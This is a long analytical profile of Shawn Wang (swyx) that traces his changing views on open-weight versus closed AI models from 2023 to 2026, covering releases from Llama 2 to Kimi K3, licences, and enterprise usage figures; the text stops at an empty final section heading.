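# Shawn Wang (swyx) on open-weight models and open-source AI

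## Shawn Wang, Latent Space and the meaning of "open" in AI

Shawn Wang, who publishes under the name swyx, is a software developer, writer and conference organiser in San Francisco. He runs Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for engineers who build products on AI models. Since 2023 he has commented, often within days of a release, on models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. These compete with models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which customers can use only through a company's service. His audience chooses between the two kinds based on cost, quality and control. The choice has also become political, because governments and AI companies disagree about how freely developers should give away the most capable models.

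### His work and his interests

Swyx started the newsletter in 2022 and added the podcast in 2023 with Alessio Fanelli, according to Latent Space's *By and for AI engineers*. Fanelli is an engineer and a partner at the investment firm Decibel, according to his conference profile, AI Engineer's *Alessio Fanelli*. The team page now lists him as founding co-host. Vibhu Sapra co-hosts the podcast, Richard MacManus heads the editorial side and swyx is chief executive. Swyx also runs the AI Engineer conferences. They grew from one event a year in 2023 and 2024 to four in 2025, and he planned at least seven for 2026, as he wrote in Latent Space's *Scaling without Slop*.

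The AI Engineer conferences are named after their audience. Latent Space's 2023 essay *The Rise of the AI Engineer* dealt with people who build products on existing models. From the start, their work included both open-source tools and APIs, the paid interfaces to models that someone else runs. The short history in AI Engineer's *Hiring Employable Agents + Startup Battlefield Finals* adds that these engineers may also host models themselves or fine-tune them, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular task.

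In 2025 swyx took on a third role, at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and owns the code editor Windsurf. In *Cognition*, his post explaining the move, he spoke of a "weird triple role" and promised to "ferociously defend the neutrality and independence" of Latent Space and the conferences. He has since interviewed Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan on Latent Space. *A note from the present* still lists all three jobs.

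Cognition has a stake in the matter because it offers customers other companies' models and also trains its own. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* calls the company an "agent lab", swyx's term for a firm that builds agents on others' models first and trains its own later. Its own models specialize in software engineering and include SWE-1.6 of April 2026, which Cognition's *Research* page describes as made for "both intelligence and model UX". Good open-weight models give such a company a cheaper supplier and a possible starting point for its own training, while good closed models give it something to offer customers at once. Cognition therefore benefits from having many strong models to choose from, and in his post on joining the company, swyx counted the growing diversity of models as an opportunity for builders.

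In *Advising & investing*, a list of 62 entries, swyx names Cognition and Temporal, which makes software for long-running workflows, as his largest holdings. Several of the others sell what users of open-weight models need: systems for serving and fine-tuning specialised models, computing power for training, and chips from the start-up MatX. He has also advised Fireworks, an inference provider, which runs open-weight models for customers and charges by use. But he has backed the person who leads the product team for the API of Google's closed Gemini models, too. He writes that companies in the portfolio get no guaranteed coverage, though he admits that knowing them well makes him more likely to feature them. In Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis*, an interview from April 2026, he argued that new kinds of chip favour open models, and in the same answer called MatX's progress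 "very rewarding for me". His argument may be right, but he has a financial interest in it, which he disclosed himself.

### What a builder gets from the weights

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model with a program that does the arithmetic. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence and whether or not its developer discloses the training data. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's machines, and users send it requests and receive answers.

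A builder who has the model file can choose where the model runs, so a bank or a hospital can keep its records on its own computers. The builder can also fine-tune the model and keep the result. Nobody can retire the model, because the builder's copy keeps working after its maker stops supporting it.

In 2023 swyx released smol developer, an early coding agent that was little more than a bundle of prompts. In the post about Cognition, he recalled that when he tried the same agent a week later, it could no longer do what he had tested it on, "on the exact same endpoints". He gives no measurements, and language models vary from one run to the next, so the story is weak evidence that anyone had changed the model. If he had had the weights on his own disk, he could have ruled out such a change.

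Closed models can also become unavailable. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its Fable 5 model, and one developer publicly counted eighteen days since the "ban". Latent Space's *Sonnet 5 today, and Fable 5 tomorrow* (2026) then reported that Anthropic could release it again after "some work with the government". A shortage of computing capacity can also limit access. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its capacity. If K3 had been a closed model, new customers would have had to wait. But Moonshot published the weights later that month, and Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) lists Baseten, Modal, Fireworks, Together and several other companies that offered it on the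 first day.

Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it, though. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes. The newsletter reported calculations that a person preparing to host the model had posted on Reddit. A server with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what the weights require. Eight H200s have about 1.13 terabytes, which is also too little. Of the machines he considered, only one with eight B300s, at about 2.3 terabytes, could hold the whole model and leave enough memory to run it. A commenter guessed that the experiment would cost half a million dollars. The same issue describes a hobbyist who ran a compressed version of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6-35B on a ten-year-old server with 32 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chip. It produced five to ten tokens (word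 fragments) a second, which was slow but usable.

Builders who want a very large open-weight model will therefore mostly rent it from an inference provider. They give up some of the privacy of running it in house, although providers also compete on privacy. Ollama, for instance, offered K3 with hosting in the United States or Europe and a promise to retain no data, as AINews reported. Builders can still switch providers without changing models. A closed service instead lets them avoid buying hardware and generally offers the strongest models available. Moonshot conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best closed models of the time, according to Latent Space's *Kimi K3 2.8T-A50B* (2026).

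### Weights, code, data and licence

A developer who publishes a model's weights still has to decide whether to release the code that trains and runs it, whether to release the data it learned from, and what the licence will let others do with it. Each of these can be open while another is closed, as with Moonshot's K3. Anyone can download its weights. Moonshot also published a good deal of code, including a library for spreading the model over many chips and its environment for training agents. It did not release the training data, and readers noticed that the technical report omitted even the total number of training tokens.

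The licence falls somewhere in between. Most firms may use K3 freely, but a hosting company with more than $20 million a year in revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison compares this with the July 2025 licence for the previous generation, K2, which added only the requirement to display the name. Moonshot thus tightened the terms, while the weights remained just as easy to download. Meta had already attached conditions to free weights in 2023, when Llama 2's licence set its own threshold for very large companies.

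Open-source AI, in the strict sense, means a model with a licence that does not restrict use and enough published information for others to study and modify it. K3's licence alone disqualifies it. AMD's Instella-MoE comes much closer, since AMD released versions saved at successive stages of training, along with the settings, data mixture and code, but at 16 billion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) it is less than a hundredth of K3's size. Larger models can also be released more openly. Latent Space (2026) reported that in June 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, together with synthetic training data and training recipes.

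People in the field still use "open source" loosely. The newsletter's account of K3's release says that the licence is "open weights" and falls short of open source, but a few paragraphs later it calls K3 an open-source model when describing Cognition's tests. Some commentators defend this usage, arguing that the distinction is often impractical at this scale and that weights one can inspect and fine-tune are valuable whatever else is missing. Builders can largely do without the training data, because they can fine-tune a model without knowing what it first learned from. The licence terms matter more to them, since a hosting company above Moonshot's revenue threshold can download K3 freely but cannot sell it without Moonshot's consent. Researchers who want to trace a model's behaviour back to its training need the data more than a permissive licence.

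### Reading the record

Swyx's views on this are scattered across material of very uneven quality. Latent Space has recorded live group discussions soon after important releases. They contain first impressions, and a remark is evidence of swyx's view only where the recording or a speaker label identifies him. Opinions expressed by Fanelli and guests are their own, even when swyx doesn't object.

Interviews make it easier to attribute views to swyx, but their transcripts and summaries can misstate his words. In the April 2026 conversation, Jacob Effron, host of the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether companies should train their own models, and swyx's reply is transcribed as "all models have gone up". He very likely said "own models", since he went on to talk about companies that do their "own model training", but "open models" would sound much the same and mean something else.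 Cognition's SWE-1.6 also appears in the transcript as "suite 1.6". In the unsigned summary above the transcript, he "has turned more bullish on open source", but his own phrase in the passage on chips is "open models". That difference is important here, so his spoken words are better evidence than the summary.

Essays under his own name give his considered position and sometimes his doubts about it. In the one on joining Cognition, he admits that his case for agent labs is less compelling than his other arguments, because he has no great answer to what happens if OpenAI does the same thing.

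AINews needs the most care. It is a weekday newsletter, now a section of Latent Space. A typical issue opens with a comment, from a line to several paragraphs long, followed by a recap, thousands of words long, of what people have been posting. The K3 issues drew on 12 Reddit forums and 544 Twitter accounts. Language models write the recaps. AINews' *Somebody give Andrej some H100s already* (2024) credited them to Claude 3 Opus, "best of 4 runs", underneath a separate comment on how cheaply one could now train a small GPT-2. The fullest account of the method is an editor's note in Latent Space's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs launches with a $1B seed* (2026). According to the note, on most days a person writes the opening, and people select the recap from several models' attempts. When one story dominates the day, a model may write a long report on it. That day's report was by GPT 5.4, chosen over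 other models.

In 2025 swyx had described the newsletter as "99% curated by LLMs", which seems to conflict with human selection, unless he meant the volume of text. Either way, the recap is no guide to his opinions. For example, the K3 recap includes the opinion that the release makes future advanced systems more likely to be open, but that opinion came from someone on Twitter and was relayed by a model.

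The openings are harder to attribute. AINews began as his own project, and he kept it when most of his company, Smol AI, moved to Cognition, so he probably wrote the early ones. By 2026 he had hired help. The June 30 opening mentions swyx in the third person, as one of the day's conference speakers, and introduces MacManus as "our newest staff writer"; the one on the release of K3's weights uses "we". Neither is signed, and the editor's note of March 2026 ends only with "Ed." Elsewhere swyx identifies himself. *5 trends that defined AI engineering at World’s Fair 2026* (MacManus, 2026) has a line labelled "swyx's note" near the top, and in *Scaling without Slop* the words "Alessio and I" identify him as the writer. An opening without any such clue is best credited to the newsletter. It is still some evidence of his views, since he runs the publication and could change its editorial line,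 but it is not a statement in his own voice.

It also matters which copy one reads. On Latent Space, the issue announcing K3 opens with the comment "a great week for open models continues". In the archive of AINews (2026), the same issue begins "a quiet day." and omits that comment, so a reader of the archive alone would conclude that the newsletter had not commented on the largest open-weight model yet announced. The archive also omits the newsletter's June 23 comment on an Anthropic product. The headings can also be wrong. The one for K3 includes "A50B", meaning 50 billion parameters in use at any moment, but when Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, the number was 104 billion.

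Leaving out the recaps and crediting the unsigned comments to the newsletter leaves a smaller set of remarks that are certainly swyx's. Most are friendly to open models, but that alone doesn't show whether he favours openness on principle or because it serves builders. If he favours it on principle, he would want weights published even in a year when closed models were better and cheaper, and would probably care about the licence and the data too. If his reasons are practical, his support would weaken in such a year and recover when prices and quality changed.

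## His reactions to open releases, from Llama to Kimi K3

Swyx's reactions to individual releases help distinguish these two positions because they run from 2023, when open models were plainly worse than closed ones, to 2026, when the best open models came close.

### The leaked Google memo

In early May 2023, a memo by Luke Sernau, a software engineer at Google, leaked. Its best-known line was "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", meaning that neither company had anything to keep competitors out. Sernau argued that people outside the big companies were improving open models faster than Google could improve its own. Meta had shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers that spring, and within weeks outsiders had fine-tuned them into two much better models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Swyx and Fanelli hosted a live discussion of the memo on Twitter with the developer and blogger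 Simon Willison, and published it as Latent Space's *No Moat* (2023). Willison already had Vicuna running on his phone, and swyx admitted that he didn't but felt he should.

Swyx took the memo seriously but didn't share its alarm. He called it the first "highly credible statement" that open models would not trail closed ones. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, had long maintained that they would, because a closed developer can adopt whatever the open ones discover. Swyx also said "I don't get the panic", since Google had its users' calendars, email and documents, and a rival with an equally good model would not.

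He was more interested in LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. With LoRA, the builder leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. Suppose one layer of the model is a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The correction is the product of two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the layer computes with W + BA. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. People can therefore share corrections as small files, and the memo proposed stacking several of them on one model. Swyx wanted to install abilities on a model the way JavaScript programmers install packages.

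Willison pointed out that a correction fits only the exact model it was trained on, so a company that retrains its model every few months makes everyone's corrections useless. He imagined a five-year-old open model beating a brand-new one because people all over the world had spent years adding to it. Swyx found this fascinating, but it hasn't happened. Moonshot alone released K2.5, K2.6 and K3 between January and July 2026, and a builder who wanted the best open model had to start again each time.

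Near the end swyx passed on a rumour, which proved correct, that Mark Zuckerberg would release LLaMA officially. He looked for confirmation while the others talked, found a single tweet and called it "completely unsourced". Willison had heard from a Meta researcher that the company would never take the risk.

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and this time it allowed commercial use. Swyx and Fanelli held another live session the same day. In the show notes to Latent Space's *Llama 2*, which Fanelli compiled, the case for open models rests on control and on sensitive data, which many organisations could not send to an outside company. The notes also include complaints from that summer. Users suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, which OpenAI denied, and they found OpenAI's service unreliable and its models retired too quickly. According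 to the notes, though, an organisation running Llama 2 itself would get something roughly as good as GPT-3.5 and "nowhere near" GPT-4 or Claude 2.

Swyx supported building a business on open models because OpenAI could not retire the model "on you" every three months. He called this "a perfectly reasonable tradeoff" for people who wanted that stability and could accept falling behind the best models. His endorsement was limited, since he didn't say that most builders should make the trade and he assumed it meant giving something up.

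He also defended how Meta trained the models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that the best use of a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. Meta used 2 trillion. Swyx explained that Chinchilla counts only the cost of training, while a company that serves a model also pays each time it runs. Extra training can make a small model good enough to replace a larger, more expensive one, and when the weights are open, anyone who downloads and runs the model gets the saving.

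The licence had two unusual terms. One required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on the release date to get separate permission from Meta. Fanelli thought of Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and swyx joked that Meta "should just name people". The other term, which swyx brought up, forbade anyone to use Llama 2 to train a different language model. He rephrased it as a commandment: thou shalt have no other models before Llama. Willison explained that the aim was to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He complained that nobody could say what would count as a "large language model" in six months' time, and Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, thought it ridiculous even to try to enforce such clauses. Swyx added that Meta had itself used other companies' models to evaluate Llama 2,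 which a strict reading of those companies' similar clauses would not allow.

His sharpest disagreement with Willison was about training data. Meta had described the first LLaMA's data in detail but kept quiet about Llama 2's. Willison suspected this was because of the lawsuits over pirated books, and swyx recalled that another project had copied the first LLaMA's data recipe line for line. Willison called the secrecy infuriating because, when choosing between models, he needed to know things like how much code each had been trained on to judge what it would be good at. Swyx said builders didn't need to know the data if they could test the model for everything that mattered to them. He thought people would have to live with AI becoming more of a black box, even when the weights were open. Willison answered that between two equally capable models he would choose the one whose training data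 he knew. He cited Falcon, an open model with "very different opinions" on human rights abuses in the Middle East, and said he wanted to know where those opinions came from. Swyx partly conceded the point, saying that all anyone could do was ask for more transparency.

Willison had the stronger argument. A test can catch Falcon giving an odd answer, but it can't show a buyer where the answer came from or which other subjects have the same problem. Swyx's condition was also hard to meet. Minutes earlier, he had dismissed HumanEval, then the usual test of coding ability, as a poor guide to how people use coding assistants, and said the field needed new tests. A test is also of little use if the model was trained on its questions. Swyx accepted this in Latent Space's *2024 Year in Review*, where he said private test sets were necessary to prevent such contamination. In his favour, hardly any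 of the strong models of 2023 came with a full account of their data, so a builder who had to choose one that week could judge them only by testing.

### Mixtral and the price of running it

On 8 December 2023 the French company Mistral tweeted only a link to an 87-gigabyte download. Willison (2023) reported in *Mixtral of experts* that the download held the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has eight alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token, so the model uses only a fraction of its parameters per token. Mistral claimed that Mixtral beat the largest version of Llama 2 on most benchmarks and ran six times faster.

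AI News' *Mamba v Mistral v Hyena* (2023) called Mixtral "a classical attention model, done well". A week later, AI News' *Mixtral-Instruct beats Gemini Pro (and matches GPT3.5)* (2023) called it "very impressive" for an open model that could run on a laptop. Both comments are unsigned, but swyx probably wrote them, because swyx (2023) signed a similar short opening in *not much happened today*, published between the two.

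When he spoke about Mistral, he mostly talked about money. Latent Space's *The Four Wars of the AI Stack*, the podcast's review of December 2023, had a segment on what Mixtral cost to run. He returned to the subject on 1 March 2024, in the podcast's *Top 5 Research Trends + OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, Groq Math*. The chip company Groq was selling access to Mixtral and Llama 2 at 27 cents per million tokens, and swyx had built a spreadsheet to find out whether it could be making money. He estimated that a provider using Nvidia's H100 chips would break even at about 50 cents. To run Llama 2, Groq needed 576 cards costing $2.3 million, against $300,000 for eight H100s. Spread over five years, that is $460,000 a year against $60,000. Groq could still bring its costs down to twenty-odd cents, but only if it served 500 requests at once and used 80 per cent of its memory bandwidth, which he thought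 was a generous assumption. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, had told him that Groq was simply burning money.

Outsiders could do this calculation because Mixtral's size and design were public and anyone could sell it. Several companies were in effect offering the same product, which pushed its price towards the cost of running it. Swyx gave no general verdict on Mistral in the recap, but he treated its model as a commodity, which is a compliment coming from a builder.

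He did comment there on the licence for Gemma, a pair of small open-weight models that Google had just released. He said Gemma was "not actually technically open source" because the terms told users to make reasonable efforts to update to new versions. He said that people disliked this but that it depended on one's stance on open source, and he did not give his own.

### DeepSeek

In the same recap, swyx gave some early praise to DeepSeek, which he described as a "weird lab" attached to a Chinese hedge fund. In its paper on mixtures of experts, DeepSeek proposed using 64 small experts where others used eight, plus one or two that were always on to hold common knowledge. Swyx told everyone interested in the technique to read the paper, but he rated its potential as only medium because he expected a one-off gain.

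At the end of 2024 he was nonetheless gloomy about open models. OpenAI had released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The largest notable open model was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. In the Latent Space review of the year, swyx called the model very slow and very expensive to run, and said most people used it only as a teacher for distilling smaller models. He thought that o1 was widening the gap between open and closed models, and that an "open source industrial complex" was invested in saying the gap was narrowing.

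His argument still matters because people still draw the charts he objected to. If a test has a maximum of 100 and the best closed model scores 95, an open model at 90 looks close behind. Next year's closed model can gain at most five points, even if it is far better, so the lines converge regardless of the real gap. He was right about such charts, but their flaw doesn't prove that the gap was growing. He also doubted that open models would match o1 "for a while". Later in the episode he partly undercut his own case by observing that DeepSeek had built a reasoning model with two months' notice and that it was unclear how much of a moat OpenAI had.

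DeepSeek published R1 a few weeks later, on 20 January 2025. AI News' *DeepSeek R1* (2025) counted eight models, two with 671 billion parameters and six small ones built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. It used the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation, which Meta had forbidden with Llama 2.

The unsigned comment focused mainly on the small models. DeepSeek had first trained a large model by reinforcement learning, setting it problems with answers that a program could check and rewarding correct ones. After further rounds of training, it had the large model write out solutions, threw away the wrong ones and assembled 800,000 examples. It then fine-tuned the small models on these examples, including the reasoning. This worked better than using reinforcement learning directly on a small model,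 probably because a weak model seldom solves a hard problem, so there is little to reward, whereas each example shows it a whole solution. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, beating GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The issue's heading advertised a recipe for bringing such models up to "Sonnet/4o level", which is too strong, since the scores it gave were all for mathematics.

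Swyx gave his own interpretation that spring in a joint episode with the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* (Latent Space, 2025). When Jacob Effron said he was surprised how fast open source had caught up on reasoning, swyx objected to the label, saying that DeepSeek had caught up and that there was "no team open source", only companies that choose to publish or not. He said "we got lucky" with DeepSeek and that most of the others were distilling from it. He thought distillation was a much lower bar than training a competitive model from scratch. He didn't know whether anyone else was training one from scratch in the open, and was waiting for Llama 4. He also quoted an estimate that open models had about 5 per cent of enterprise use.

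This fits what he had said about Meta since 2023. Discussing the Google memo, he noted that Meta had got "a bunch of free work" out of people who built on LLaMA. On the day Llama 2 came out, he compared it with PyTorch and React, free software that earns Meta nothing directly but that outsiders improve at no cost to Meta. Companies that publish weights because it pays may stop when it no longer does. Swyx drew that conclusion about DeepSeek, which he said was "basically gonna stop open sourcing models".

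For a time in early 2026, his forecast that DeepSeek would stop releasing open weights might have seemed right. In April, Latent Space's *Moonshot Kimi K2.6* (2026) remarked on DeepSeek's "deafening silence since v3.2". But DeepSeek then released its V4 models, again with open weights. Swyx's reasoning, that companies choose release by release, has held up better. Reddit users whose comments appear in the same April issue said that Alibaba had stopped publishing the weights of its larger Plus models and had never published those of its Max models, while it continued to give away smaller ones. One commenter approved, because the big models paid for the rest.

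He was less satisfied with his own record. Friends from his years in finance had asked why he hadn't tipped them off before R1 drove down Nvidia's share price. He replied that the work had been public, but admitted in the joint episode that he had been "too passive" in drawing attention to it.

### Kimi K2.6 and K3

By 2026 the newsletter no longer depended on Llama for major open releases to cover. Its April comment on Kimi K2.6 opens with "Yay Kimi!!!" and credits Moonshot with leading the Chinese open-model developers all year. It calls the release an "incredible gift to the ecosystem", but "not as technically impressive in isolation" as K2.5, and notes that Moonshot had not disclosed how much further training it had done. Some of the enthusiasm rests on Moonshot's own figures. In web design, for example, K2.6 won or tied 68.6 per cent of comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini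 won the other 31.4 per cent, but without the number of ties one can't tell whether K2.6 was well ahead or only level.

The comment also places Moonshot "far above" companies that merely make open versions of the leading models. It adds in brackets that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers in February of distilling Claude. In swyx's terms, the difference is between training from scratch and clearing the lower bar. Benchmark scores can't show which Moonshot did, because a model can score well either way. Answering that would require knowing what Moonshot trained on, the kind of information that Willison had asked for in 2023 and that swyx had thought builders could do without.

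The comment on K3, which followed in July, is shorter and more playful. It says that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had been getting "a bit too much love" and that it was time for Kimi to fight back. For rankings, it refers readers to Willison and to Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and says great surprises there are unlikely given K3's size. The heading calls K3 "the largest open model ever released" and compares it with Claude Opus 4.8 in ability and with the cheaper Sonnet 5 in price. On that day, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own apps and API, and the weights had been promised but not yet released.

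Such an early comment is good evidence that the model's size, its price and the race between Chinese companies caught swyx's attention. He didn't mention the licence or the training data. The comment is poor evidence of how useful the model would be to builders, because almost nobody had used it for real work, and it doesn't show whether swyx would choose it for his own. The comparison with Opus 4.8 had some independent support. The testing company Artificial Analysis, whose first results Latent Space relayed in the recap, judged the two models comparable and ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

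Other first-day numbers were harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis reported that K3 answered 46 per cent of factual questions correctly, up from 33 for K2.6, while the hallucination rate rose from 39 to 51 per cent. That rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Across all questions, wrong answers rose only slightly, from about 26 per cent to about 28. The share of questions the model declined to answer changed more, falling from 41 per cent to 26, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants a model to admit what it doesn't know.

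## Usage figures and his change of mind about open models for builders

In spring 2025, swyx said that open models had about 5 per cent of enterprise use. He was repeating a figure from one interview, though it had changed slightly. A year later he dropped the view he had based on it.

### The 5 per cent figure

Ankur Goyal runs Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI products to companies such as Instacart, Stripe and Zapier. In September 2024 he was swyx's guest on the Latent Space episode *Production AI Engineering starts with Evals*. When swyx brought up "the decline of open source in production", Goyal corrected him, saying that it was fine-tuning that had declined. Swyx still asked for a number for open source. Goyal said he didn't have an exact one because of how customers deploy Braintrust, often keeping their data in their own cloud, but he said that "among customers running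 in production, it's less than 5%."

He may have meant 5 per cent of the customers or 5 per cent of their requests. Either way, he was counting only software companies that already had AI features in use and paid to test them. That leaves out hobbyists, researchers, and organizations such as a hospital that runs a model on its own computers without using Braintrust. The show notes then put adoption of open models at "<5% and DECLINING", which combines his number with the trend he had described for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can decline without open models losing users, since OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune its closed models.

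Swyx was surprised, because he had often heard that companies wanted control over their models. Goyal thought they wanted availability. Swyx said they could get that from inference providers such as Together and Fireworks, but Goyal replied that every time he benchmarked one, he found a bug and texted the chief executive. The low figure therefore partly reflected how immature the providers were, and that could change even if the models didn't.

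In the joint episode of spring 2025, according to Latent Space's transcript, swyx attributed to Goyal an estimate for "enterprises" in general of "like 5% and going down". Jacob Effron suggested that companies were still looking for uses for AI, so they tried the most powerful model they could get to see whether anything worked. By the time they found something, he said, a new generation of models was out and they started again. If Effron was right, the low share was temporary, because a company saves almost nothing by running a trial of a few thousand requests on a cheaper model, but a great deal once its product makes millions of requests a day.

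### The reversal of April 2026

When Effron asked him in April 2026 what he had changed his mind about, swyx said he had been "kind of bearish on open models". He recalled Goyal's 5 per cent and said of the share, "I think it's going up." He gave no new number, but called this probably the most significant change in his thinking and was asking himself what else he had got wrong.

One of his reasons was that two providers, Fireworks (which he has advised) and Together, were "crushing", according to Latent Space's transcript. He also expected companies that sell fine-tuning to do well, though he thought he and Effron had written that business off a year earlier. Effron added that companies now knew what they wanted models to do and were looking for ways to do it faster and for less.

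Swyx's argument about chips, in which he has a financial interest, also depends on speed. New chips from companies such as Cerebras and Taalas can run a model at thousands of tokens a second, while he was used to fewer than a hundred. An answer of 3,000 tokens takes half a minute at 100 tokens a second, but a second and a half at 2,000. He had once been unimpressed by a doubling of speed, but he now thought that every tenfold increase made new kinds of product possible, and that builders might accept a slightly weaker model at such speeds.

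He didn't explain why this favours open models in particular. Presumably a chip company can sell access to any open-weight model on its hardware, but needs OpenAI's agreement to run GPT. Open models' advantage is limited, though, because closed models can run on the new chips too. Asked who had committed to the chips, swyx could name only Cognition and OpenAI. OpenAI's customers can get the extra speed without access to the weights.

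### Training on someone else's weights

His remaining reason was what he calls the agent-lab playbook. A company starts with the best closed models and builds a product for one field, such as programming. Its users supply many similar tasks and a record of which answers were good. With enough of both, the company trains a smaller model to do those tasks faster and at lower cost. Swyx said the aim was to cut costs drastically while keeping quality the same or slightly lower. He added that giving the model a fancy name also helps with marketing.

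Effron couldn't tell how much of the benefit was marketing. He also remembered companies that had trained models for their own fields two or three years earlier, which the next general model then overtook. Swyx replied that even without a subsidy, users of the coding tool Cursor and of Cognition's products put the companies' own models, Composer 2 and SWE-1.6, among their top four or five choices. That is weak evidence, because each company designs the menu its users choose from, and swyx works for one of them. His answer on cost is better, because a specialised model that the next general model outperforms may still be worth having if it does a routine job for a fraction of the price.

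The playbook helps open models only if companies start the last step from open weights, as Cursor did. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names the base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued the model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to deepen its knowledge of code. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning to make the model better at completing whole tasks.

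Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. After reports of the connection, Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it was proud to have provided the foundation, and that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 47.9 for Composer 1.5, and Cursor credited the continued pretraining for the improvement. A comparison with K2.5 would have been a better measure of what Cursor had added.

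Cursor started from K2.5 again for Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the new model came third on an independent index of coding agents and cost $2.50 per million output tokens, the same as Composer 2. Swyx did not say which model Cognition trained SWE-1.6 from, so of his two examples only Cursor's clearly supports his case for open models. Cursor may not need outside weights for long, because just after he and Effron recorded the episode, it made a deal with xAI, which trains its own Grok models.

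### Is the gap growing?

Effron objected that the capability gap between open and closed models seemed to be growing. Swyx said it was "really hard to tell", because developers can easily game public benchmarks. He said that even if the scores were converging, nobody would believe the models were converging as much.

Several measurements contradict Effron. Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) found that the average time open models took to match the best closed score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 in early 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate, a measure with no top score. Open models were about 4.4 months behind on it. The task length that closed models can handle doubles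 every 5.5 months, so that lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The length for open models doubled every 3.9 months, so on these figures they were catching up.

Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but the research group Epoch AI also puts the average lag at about four months. Because task length has no ceiling, this measure avoids the flaw swyx had seen in capped tests in 2024. It doesn't resolve his complaint about gaming. It also can't cover models that developers keep to themselves, and swyx's example of a leading closed model, Anthropic's Mythos, was available only to selected companies. Still, Effron offered no measurements to support his impression, and the published ones suggest the opposite.

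### Top firms and the average

Because he distrusted benchmarks, swyx looked at which models people chose to use. OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of open and closed models through a single interface, and he called its statistics "somewhat objective". He noted that people used open models there in significant volume, but that the figures needed adjusting for price because many of those models were heavily discounted.

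He then argued that the industry average was the wrong number to watch. He said the top 20 per cent of AI companies behaved very differently from the rest and were "definitely going towards more open models". The share of open models could rise among these companies even while it fell across the industry.

| Invented example | Average firms | Top firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one: total use | 80 units | 80 units | 160 units |
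| Year one: open models | 4 units (5%) | 4 units (5%) | 8 units (5%) |
| Year two: total use | 800 units | 200 units | 1,000 units |
| Year two: open models | 8 units (1%) | 40 units (20%) | 48 units (4.8%) |

The top firms' open-model share quadruples, and total use of open models grows sixfold. Yet the overall share slips from 5 to 4.8 per cent, because the average firms, which now mostly use closed models, have grown much faster. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the use of open models was not growing.

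The arithmetic works only if the top firms are a small part of the market. If they used 800 units in year two and the average firms 200, the overall share would be 16.2 per cent. The real market looks more like this second case, at least in spending. According to data from Ramp, a platform companies use to manage spending, the top 1 per cent of spenders provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue (Fortune, 2026). If companies like these were moving to open models, the overall share should have risen visibly. Swyx's distinction is reasonable, but he gave no figures for his top group, and without them he could have kept his view whether the average rose or fell.

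Other data do show that heavy users behave differently. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that teams making more than 10 million requests a month through the gateway regularly used 35 models on average, while those making between 100 and 1,000 used one. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June 2026.

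### What the gateways recorded

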